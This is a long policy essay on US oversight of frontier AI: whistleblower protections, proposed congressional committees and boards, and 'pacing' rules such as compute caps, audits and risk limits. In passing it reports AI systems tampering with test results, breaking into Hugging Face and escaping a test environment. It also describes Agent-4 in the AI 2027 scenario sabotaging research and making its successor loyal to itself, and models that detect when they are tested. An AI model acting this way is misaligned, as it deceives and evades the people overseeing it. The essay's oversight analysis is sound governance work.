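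Coxon left Anthropic after four months with none of his equity in the company, which he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, would have started to vest after six. He still holds equity in OpenAI. Kokotajlo risked money he had already earned because he wouldn't promise to keep quiet, whereas Coxon's loss seems to have come from an ordinary vesting schedule, and he didn't accuse Anthropic of punishing him.

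Compared with the anonymous signatures of 2024, this suggests at least some employees now feel able to talk openly about extreme risks. It is weak evidence about the whole industry, since Anthropic has a reputation for caution and nobody can count the people who stayed silent. Sayidali and colleagues describe a much less encouraging case from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the firing was retaliation.

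The September posts also contained mostly opinions about risk rather than secrets. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what racing would lead to. But the engineer with the falsified test results would have to reveal specific, confidential information. If she posted it on X, neither SB 53's special protections nor the federal bill would cover her. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, but they acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States.

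### Trade secrets, false alarms and classified work

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring an employee who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help others reproduce it.

Most warnings don't require this kind of information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and any safety measures that bring no competitive advantage. The engineer can show that a model changed test results without explaining how to build it. Where the technical details matter, she could give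 them to an official in confidence, but this would be safe only if existing trade secret immunity were extended to cover serious dangers as well as suspected crimes.

Insiders can also be wrong. VandeHei and Allen took the September warnings seriously but called them too vague to validate. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior House Democrat said that Coxon was mistaken and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

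This is a better argument for a good reporting channel than for leaving employees unprotected. Whistleblower laws protect the person who makes a report and don't require anyone to believe it. If the engineer reported to an office with technical staff, the staff could compare the original test records with the results the company used, and an honest mistake would do little harm. LawAI recommends a dedicated office or hotline and suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting information from AI developers. The federal bill doesn't create such an office. Some mistakes could be caught even earlier through Third Opinion, a service run by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative. Insiders can use it to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

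Employees who do classified work would be the hardest to protect. In AI 2027, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models eventually needs a security clearance. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and OpenBrain has a defence contract. The federal bill bans retaliation by employers but doesn't cover clearances. If the government withdrew the engineer's clearance, she might be unable to do her job even if the company wanted to keep her. The bill also protects only lawful disclosures, so she couldn't give classified evidence to just anyone on its list of recipients. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information from their proposed protection for going public.

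An employee who reports a danger would need an office whose staff had clearances and understood the technology. Whom the office answered to would also matter. Kokotajlo argues in an AI Futures Project post that a White House already committed to a secret project could help suppress or discredit a whistleblower, and that probably no other part of the government could shut the project down without the President's approval. If so, an office under the President's control might be the wrong place to report. The federal bill would let the employee go to Congress instead, but she would still have to find someone there who was cleared to see the evidence and could understand it.

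## Who in government should watch over AI research?

An employee who wanted to give Congress classified evidence of a danger would have trouble finding a member who was allowed to see it and could understand it. In his December 2025 guest post, Marsh proposes a committee whose members would meet both conditions. Most of the AI Futures Project's employees tentatively agree with him.

### A Joint Select Committee on AGI

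Congress sets up a select committee for a particular purpose, often for a limited time. A joint committee has members from both the House and the Senate. Marsh's committee would be small and could last two years. It would investigate the possibility of an intelligence explosion, find out what the AI companies are doing and work out how the country should prepare. It could hold hearings and subpoena company leaders, including for confidential information. Its staff would work only on AGI.

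Marsh thought that in 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches of government understood what was going on. He doesn't expect lawmakers to get PhDs in machine learning, but he wants them to know how companies train AIs, where the chips come from, and why automating AI research is the core problem. He also wants them to know which precautions must be started early because they take a long time to prepare.

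He considers the existing committees a poor fit. The obvious candidates, the Senate's commerce committee and the House's science committee, are huge and overburdened and have no subcommittee for AI. AGI also affects the work of every other committee. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least ten hearings on AI in about four months, spread across eight committees or subcommittees, and called for a single committee dedicated to technology. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which four senators ran in 2023 and 2024, also found that AI didn't fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction.

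Marsh prefers Congress to the executive branch partly because its members have different skills, ideologies and values, which matters to anyone who fears that AGI will concentrate power. Congress is also more stable, since a new President can replace the priorities and expertise of the previous administration all at once. But Congress as a whole moves slowly and can't easily discuss secrets on the open floor, so Marsh would have a few members oversee AI research.

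A temporary committee would give up part of what he likes about Congress. A dozen lawmakers have a narrower range of views than all 535, and a committee that closes after two years offers little continuity. A permanent body of experts would help with continuity, because its staff would remain after the committee closed. Congress could revive the one it had, the Office of Technology Assessment, which Newt Gingrich's Republicans got rid of in 1995, as Moran (2026) recounts in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*.

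### What the committee could stop

The committee could find out about a model a company was training, publicise the danger and propose a law, but it couldn't order the company to stop. The law would need majorities in both houses and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto.

Even getting the information might take a while. If a company defied a subpoena, the committee could go to court, which is slow, or ask for a criminal prosecution. But the prosecutors work for the President, so they might be reluctant to act against a project he supported.

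Still, a committee could help Congress find out much sooner. In AI 2027, Congress issues its subpoenas in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4. A committee already working in January could have asked OpenBrain for its test results on Agent-2. That would have given Congress nine more months to act, the first two of them before OpenBrain had a superhuman coder.

This only works if the committee exists beforehand. A new committee would need time to hire staff, get them security clearances and learn which questions to ask. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, and the committee could easily spend half that time getting organised.

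### Versions from late 2026

Several Democrats proposed something similar in the autumn of 2026. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper also suggested a Senate committee in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan Joint Committee, which would hear a range of experts and develop legislation. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

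The proposal closest to Marsh's comes from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, it calls for a committee from both houses for much the same reason as Marsh, the danger of automated AI research.

Congress can set up a joint committee by resolution, without the President's approval, which makes it easier to get than a law. But opponents in the Senate can usually hold up such a resolution unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to have at most 56 seats, so they would probably need some Republican votes. His letter won't help win them, since it recommends the committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". A committee that one party used for campaigning would also lose the variety of views that Marsh wanted from Congress.

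His complaint that hardly anyone in government understands the problem is now somewhat dated. In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) proposes considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and Van Hollen wants to prohibit it where it could let AI agents evade human control. But a ban would have to define how much help from AI is too much, because companies already use AI throughout their research. Senators would need specialist staff to write a workable definition, so the case for expertise has, if anything, become stronger.

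### Experts for the executive branch

The executive branch also lacks people who understand AGI, and Marsh suggests several ways to bring them in quickly:

- The government could set up a reserve corps of AI experts under the Defense Production Act, which allows for a reserve of executives to serve in an emergency.
- Agencies could appoint experts and consultants directly.
- Universities, nonprofits and other government departments could lend their staff through an existing secondment scheme.
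- Civilians with experience in AGI strategy and alignment could sit on an advisory board.

He would send the experts first to the White House to develop strategy and to the Commerce Department to carry it out. Within Commerce, he singles out the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models.

Pay is an obvious obstacle, since the government offers AI experts less than they can earn even at nonprofits, let alone at AI companies. Marsh also worries that administrations will hire only people who share their politics, and that managers who don't understand AGI will put off anyone used to working independently. Some people who want these jobs would also be bad choices, because they don't believe superintelligence is possible, want to build it whether or not it is aligned, or mainly want power.

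He would recruit from companies, nonprofits and universities, and put the best people in small teams with broad responsibilities. Employers who lend staff could keep paying most of their salaries. This would solve the pay problem, but an official who expects to return to an employer with a stake in AI policy may not be impartial. Publishing who pays whom would help, as would keeping borrowed staff away from decisions about their own employers.

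Marsh concedes that more expertise could do harm if it led to bad regulation or helped the executive take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor risk because the United States is fairly resistant to coups, and because he sees company leaders acting in secret as a larger danger. He seems to underestimate the risk, since in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, company leaders and officials share control of superintelligence, and competent officials make that arrangement work. Experts who answered to Congress would be less useful to a President who wanted that kind of control.

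### A commission, a Pentagon committee and a testing centre

Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress who used to advise the Commerce Secretary, wants Congress to set up a commission on AI risk. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes that it include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would have six months to write a first report on four questions: what the federal government should do and what capabilities it needs, what duties developers and users of AI should have, how information about risks should reach regulators, and which international agreements are most urgent.

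Baird points to the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks as a precedent. Within six months, a private task force she helped run had drawn up a plan for sharing intelligence, which agencies then began to follow. The official 9/11 Commission took up the recommendations over the next 20 months, and they then became law. This shows that a commission can produce good ideas quickly, but 26 months would be far too long in an intelligence explosion. Even six months would bring two years' worth of algorithmic progress at an AI research multiplier of 4, and more than 12 years' worth at a multiplier of 25. Baird partly allows for this by asking for independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews straight away.

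The annual defence bill for 2026 provided for a Pentagon committee, the AI Futures Steering Committee, to prepare the Defense Department for advanced AI, including AGI. It has no connection to the AI Futures Project. A commenter on Marsh's post called the committee tentatively promising but wanted it to bring in outside experts rather than rely on existing defence staff. The committee might notice military dangers that a civilian one would miss, but it works for a department that wants to use the technology.

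CAISI does the most relevant technical work, since its job is to evaluate AI models. But it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, as Baird points out, builds consensus on standards and is not a regulator.

| Body | Members | Powers | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Select Committee on AGI, proposed by Marsh | A few well-informed members of both houses | Hearings, subpoenas and access to confidential information | Nothing directly, though Congress could act on its findings |
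| Joint select committee, proposed by the Center for American Progress | Members of both houses | Whatever Congress gave it | Nothing without further action by Congress |
| AI Commission, proposed by Baird | Lawmakers, former officials, companies, public interest groups and experts | Recommendations | Nothing |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Defence officials | Advice on defence policy | At most the Pentagon's own projects, if its leaders agreed |
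| CAISI | Government technical staff | Evaluations and work on standards | Nothing |

None of these bodies could halt a training run at a private company. Proposals to strengthen the Commerce Department would also mostly help it gather information. A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would help NIST track how much AI contributes to building the next generation of AI, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. In September, senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Three broader bills would let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed.

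Better information is still worth having, because an official with the power to stop a project needs to know when to use it. But anyone who sets up one of these bodies should decide in advance who will act on its warnings. Otherwise, CAISI might find that a model is dangerous and the company could carry on anyway.

### Closed doors and control by a few

Overseers need access to secrets, which could make them another small group that knows about the most powerful AIs while the public doesn't. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee ends up controlling the AIs it was supposed to watch.

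In 2023 Schumer organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators met technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could assess what the executives told the senators. The resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because the public knew little about what was in them or why they mattered.

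That is plausible but hard to establish. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and Congress fails to pass most bills anyway. The forums also differed from Marsh's committee in that the executives came as guests and the senators weren't using subpoenas to check their claims.

The 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though it dealt with national security, as Hickok and Rotenberg note. An AGI committee could do the same and meet in private only to discuss details that would help someone steal or copy a model. For example, the committee might hear in private how a model had escaped its test environment, then announce the escape and ask the company in public why it was still using the model. If the committee could decide for itself what to publish, the White House couldn't keep the whole matter secret by classifying it, though members would need a procedure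 for challenging a classification.

One reader of Marsh's post objected to government oversight more fundamentally, and would much rather power stay with the heads of the AI companies than go to politicians such as Trump, Harris, Putin or Xi. But a committee that can only investigate makes it harder for both companies and politicians to use AI in secret, and it doesn't transfer power from one to the other. The objection is much stronger against a body that also runs the AIs, so the safest rule is probably that nobody who oversees a model may direct its work.

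### Doubts about a Manhattan Project for AI

The government's most ambitious option would be to build AGI itself. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to do this (The Washington Times, 2024).

Marsh is unsure whether this would be good or bad. A single project might end the race between American companies. But it would concentrate power, and the government might run it badly, since he thinks private companies are typically much more competent. Government control also wouldn't make the official in charge any more careful than a chief executive. He is not optimistic that a purely American project would solve alignment, particularly if its leaders didn't treat it as a priority.

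Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to limit the danger if the United States sets up such a project. She isn't one of the AI 2027 authors and takes no position on whether the project is a good idea. She proposes, among other measures, a board that can refuse permission for the project to continue, a power the other oversight bodies lack.

The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts. Congress would give it legal authority over each training run that used a new level of compute, and over the use of new models in the project's own research. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on the site. The technical teams would have to present a safety case at four points:

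- before they start to train a model
- after pre-training, the long first stage of training, and before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour
- before internal deployment
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute

At each point, a supermajority of the board would have to vote to continue. If the teams couldn't make a convincing case, the project would wait. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such delays because it may be possible to train very advanced models before anyone knows how to show that they are safe.

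The voting rule would have changed the outcome of the race ending in AI 2027, where the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Continuing would have required two-thirds of the votes, so OpenBrain would have had to stop. The company leaders on the committee would also have had no vote unless they qualified as independent experts.

Some dangers would need a response before a vote could be held, so any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague. This colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't persuade them not to stop the run. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour and, if the threat seemed credible, to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board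 would decide whether to resume. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the staff's power to halt training to that of workers in Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

She acknowledges that a spy could abuse this rule to sabotage the project. But even with a multiplier of 50, an hour-long false alarm would set the project back by only about two days of progress at the old human speed. That delay seems reasonable if the alternative is to let a model escape while a junior engineer looks for someone with the authority to stop it.

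To avoid giving the board too much power, Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to technical safety. It could stop the project but couldn't decide how to use the AI or negotiate with China. She admits that the line is blurry, since members who feared China might accept more risk. Her model for appointments is the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and at most three of the five can belong to the same party. But that board can only give advice, so a President would have more reason to pack one whose decisions were binding.

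It would also be hard to find enough qualified members. Machine learning researchers don't necessarily know much about catastrophic risk, and many of those who know about it work for the companies or would work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from CAISI and from independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. The White House, the Commerce Department and a committee in Congress would probably try to hire the same few people.

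## How could the United States slow its own AI companies?

With better oversight, the government could learn that a company was moving too fast, but no federal law limits how fast a company may develop more capable AI. In August 2026, five authors at the AI Futures Project proposed four kinds of limit in response to AI company employees who had just asked the government to help prepare for a slowdown.

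### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324.

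Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown, and their views on the danger varied a lot. Dean Ball, who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. The blogger thezvi quotes both in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

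Fist and colleagues examined the reasoning behind the letter. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it was much less clear how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They still favoured some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

But the letter left open what a slowdown would consist of. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means", and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a good one in time. The August post tries to work one out. It defines pacing as delaying the date when companies develop AI above a stated capability level, and proposes starting with the simplest option and moving towards ones that are better but harder to carry out.

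### A temporary halt

The simplest option is for the government to order companies to stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. It could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Auditing would be fairly easy because any training run or experiment would break the rule, whatever its purpose.

A company could cheat by running experiments in a data centre that the auditors didn't know about. It could also let a friendly firm use its models as an ordinary customer, do AI research with them and pass back the results. Lifland raises both problems in his November post, and they affect nearly every other option too.

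The halt would also stop most of the company's safety research, which needs compute too. Outsiders could still study the released models, but the company could not test safer ways to train the next one.

A weaker halt that covered only large training runs would allow more research, but Lifland argues that it would create a "software overhang". Engineers would keep finding better algorithms without using them, so progress could jump when training resumed, and China might steal the algorithms in the meantime. Requiring all AI compute to be used for inference mostly avoids this, since finding better algorithms takes experiments. Leicht opposes any pause because he thinks progress would later resume from a worse position. The AI 2027 authors treat the halt as a stopgap, and might skip it if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

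### Minimum shares of compute

Under the second option, companies could resume research on a small scale. For example, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. Kokotajlo made a simpler proposal to the Senate in September. He suggested cutting the share of compute that companies spend on AI research and development to, for example, 10%, and cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half. The table shows how each proposal would affect a company with 100 units of compute.

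| Use of compute | Roughly now | Kokotajlo's testimony | August proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, apart from published safety work | 50 | 10 | At most 5 |
| Outside customers | Part of the other 50 | Part of the other 90 | At least 70 |
| Published safety research | Part of the other 50 | Part of the other 90 | At least 25 |

The 5 units in the last column have to cover everything else the company does, including training its next model and running AI for its own staff. They might not even cover idle chips. In an example Larsen and Dean published in November, 7 of every 100 units are idle because they are spares, out of service or not yet running. That company could not devote 95 units to customers and safety, so the rule would have to apply only to compute in use.

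A fixed share also becomes less strict as a company grows. If a company's total compute rose from 100 units to 500, Kokotajlo's 10% share would allow 50 units for research, as much as the company used before the cap. With a 5% share, total compute would have to grow tenfold to allow the same amount. The August authors want the government to measure AI capabilities regularly and adjust the minimum shares if progress is still too fast.

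Kokotajlo mentions lower prices for consumers and more safety research as possible uses for the freed compute. The main loss would be whatever good the delayed models would have done, for instance in medicine. Companies would also lose some trade secrets, because they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share.

The same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, a problem the authors address through publication. If a team finds a way to make a model check its own reasoning, for example, the model may deceive people less but may also get better at mathematics. An auditor would find it hard to classify the project, but much easier to check that the team has published its work. A company also gains less from disguising capability research as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

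This removes much of the reason to cheat, but the research still happens. If 25 units of published work produced better algorithms, the whole industry and China could use them. thezvi likes the idea of reserving compute for safety but sees obvious problems in defining what counts.

Larsen and Dean's November proposal is stricter. They count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. Much useful safety research would therefore compete with training the next model for the same small allowance.

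*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) questions whether the compute for safety should come from capability research. Gan, an economist, models a company that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. In the baseline model, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

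If this is right, companies could get most of the benefit without delaying new AI models. But in Gan's model, the regulator limits how long any capability may be delayed, and safety research reduces the danger. The AI 2027 authors want a delay partly for other reasons, such as giving governments time to reach an international agreement. They would also trust a company's safety research less if the company was still racing.

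### How auditors would check the shares

Larsen and Dean describe the auditing in more detail. A company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person or account responsible and, depending on the type of job, the model or data involved. AIs and people would sort the jobs into capability work and other work. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify them.

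Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company had classed as non-capability work. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to appear. If each draw is independent, a project that used 10% of the compute classed as non-capability would have about a 96% chance of being in the sample, and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance. A small project that ran all year would almost certainly appear in one of the reports, though someone would still have to notice that the company had misclassified it.

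Larsen and Dean worry most about research on other people's computers and about misclassified work, since both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. Staff with a target to meet will tend to label borderline projects in whatever way helps them meet it. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that meant 6 units in every 100, a company allowed 5 units of private research could run 11 undetected.

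They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with heavier penalties, such as financial reports. Executives who could be liable for a false figure would have good reason to check it themselves.

Auditors would also need a legal right to enter, like the one bank examiners have. A reader of the August post warned on the AI Futures Project blog that a company could otherwise restrict access as soon as an audit threatened its training plans.

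### Older models for AI research

The third option restricts which models a company may use to automate AI research. The authors' best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, though the delay could change over time. They recommend adopting either this rule or the compute shares.

Under a nine-month rule, OpenBrain's superhuman coder of March 2027 couldn't have helped with research until December, when the company reaches superintelligence in the story. Older models would have had to do the work until then, so progress would have been much slower. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself, as Agent-4 does.

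Auditors would need to check the age of each model and which models the company used for AI research. They would still have to account for all the company's compute, since a new model could be running on hidden chips. The company might also use a competitor's newer model, or get the results from a customer who had used the company's own newer model.

A company might also argue about the model's age. One reader objected that it would be quite hard to say when training ends, because companies keep adjusting models after the first long training run. If small updates didn't restart the nine-month wait, a company could greatly improve an old model through a series of them. But if every update restarted it, a company that fixed a safety problem would have to wait another nine months.

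The same reader feared that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. The rule lets a company sell a new model, so customers would provide some feedback. But the company wouldn't see how the model behaved as an AI researcher for nine months, and by then it might have eight months' worth of stronger models waiting.

### A monthly limit on risk

The authors think a limit on risk would be ideal if the government could run it well. Independent assessors would examine each company's safety case and estimate the probability that its work would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The government might require each company to keep that probability below 1% per month.

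A risk limit has the advantage of giving companies credit for being careful. Suppose an algorithm is a tenth as efficient as the usual one but much safer. Compute shares give companies little reason to adopt it, whereas a risk limit would encourage them to agree to use it, because it would lower all their risk estimates. A company with a strong safety case could also go faster and use its better models for safety research. thezvi finds this option the most interesting of the four, although it is harder to implement.

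A company that stayed at the limit of 1% risk per month for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. If three companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 30%. The 1% figure is only an example, but it shows how strict a monthly limit has to be.

Assessors also probably couldn't tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 3% risk, because they can't check such estimates against past catastrophes. Two competent teams might differ by a factor of ten. Companies could look for lenient assessors or withhold awkward evidence. The evidence may also get worse. Kokotajlo told the senators that AIs increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that their reasoning is becoming harder to read.

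The authors concede that subjective estimates make this option more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. An administration could pressure assessors to pass a company it favoured or fail one it disliked. A count of chip hours would be much harder to manipulate, which is a good reason to start with the cruder rules. The assessors would also need time to prepare, since they would have to recognise when a company was using AI to automate research.

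### When to start

Lifland wrote in November 2026 that companies should start pacing as soon as possible, which would be well before they reached the superhuman coder milestone. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company with 1,000 research engineers could run as 30,000 copies on 5% of its compute, with each copy completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

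The authors now also use a milestone called the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to a reader, the team's model gave a date of June 2028 for this milestone as of August. Kokotajlo told the Senate that AIs already write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but that humans still direct the research.

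Lifland distinguishes conditional pacing, which applies only when a test or risk estimate indicates a need for it, from unconditional pacing, which doesn't depend on models reaching a particular capability level. An example of unconditional pacing is a 10% cap on AI research compute throughout the approach to superintelligence. Conditional pacing avoids needless delay, but someone has to detect in time that a model has met the condition.

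Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Waiting until the superhuman coder arrives to impose the cap would leave even less time, because research would already be speeding up.

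### Does the government have the power?

The August paper says the US government could require pacing "today with essentially no further preparation". This claim is more convincing technically than legally. One reader replied that no statute mentions compute shares or caps on capabilities. The President could try emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court has ruled that these don't authorise peacetime tariffs, and judges might be just as sceptical of using them to slow AI. The Defense Production Act is meant to increase factory production, so using it to restrict data centres would be new.

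The reader estimated that passing a new law and then writing the detailed rules would take four to six years. Others objected that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the 11 September attacks, and that the government had already put informal pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. But informal pressure depends on who is President and can end suddenly. The most useful suggestion was to draft a bill now, so that Congress has a text ready after the next serious incident.

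### Would China catch up?

The August paper argues that a slowdown by American companies would slow Chinese companies too, which would limit how much ground China gained. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and they steal algorithms, so they would make less progress if American models were weaker and there were fewer new algorithms to steal. The paper still favors turning a domestic slowdown into an international one as early as possible.

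This reply is only partly reassuring, since it doesn't address what happens once a rival has caught up by copying. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives a better answer. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that its research lead is only a few months and could vanish if China stole a model.

Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9. If China spends half a unit on research and America matches it, China has half a unit left for other uses and America has 8.5. With 17 times as much compute left over, America could run far more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces.

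How well this works depends on the cap. At 10%, American companies would have 0.9 units for capability research, almost twice China's 0.5. At 5%, they would have only 0.45, divided among several competitors, while China might pool its own. So if China devoted half its compute to research, America could lose its research advantage under the August figures but would probably keep it under Kokotajlo's. Parrack's argument is also weaker if export controls fail and China can get many more chips.

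He suggests that pacing might slow development less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. This is plausible for a mild slowdown, but the cuts in the August post go far beyond what a company would choose just to avoid mistakes.

### What company leaders have said and done

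By June 2026, both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted that someone might have to control the speed of AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that democratic governments, not any one lab, should decide the pace. But the company wanted CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate models and recommend changes without the power to block a release. On 4 June, Anthropic asked leading labs to consider a coordinated pause, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposed giving the government the power to block unsafe models, much as regulators do with aircraft.

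Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman saying that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that companies might "have to pace" AI development so that society could prepare. OpenAI's official response to the July letter was less urgent. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that the world would need to slow AI's progress if it someday became fast enough.

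In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly that summer, and that a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack but more capable might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. He also called for companies in democracies to agree on limits, and for talks with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

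Amodei uses "pacing" in a slightly different sense from the AI 2027 authors. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but supports legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a 14-day version of the speed limit already applies inside Anthropic. Fourteen days would make little difference to the timetable in AI 2027, but it could give evaluators a chance to catch an obvious problem.

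OpenAI has held back some of its models. In August it decided that one called Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy and locked it down, thezvi reported, though Altman still planned to release it soon. In late September the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, thezvi noted in *AI #195*.

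Shelving a product is costly, so this is good evidence that safety tests can affect OpenAI's decisions. But it is weak evidence of pacing, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed pacing but hadn't "meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He judges pacing by whether progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI slows measurably.

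Company leaders often say they can't slow down alone because a competitor would overtake them. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the situation is now dangerous enough that a company should stop capability research even if others continue, and that this would make it easier for the others to stop too. Verified disclosures would help, because a company could prove to competitors that it had cut its research.

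### The antitrust suit and the advantage to incumbents

Companies that agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

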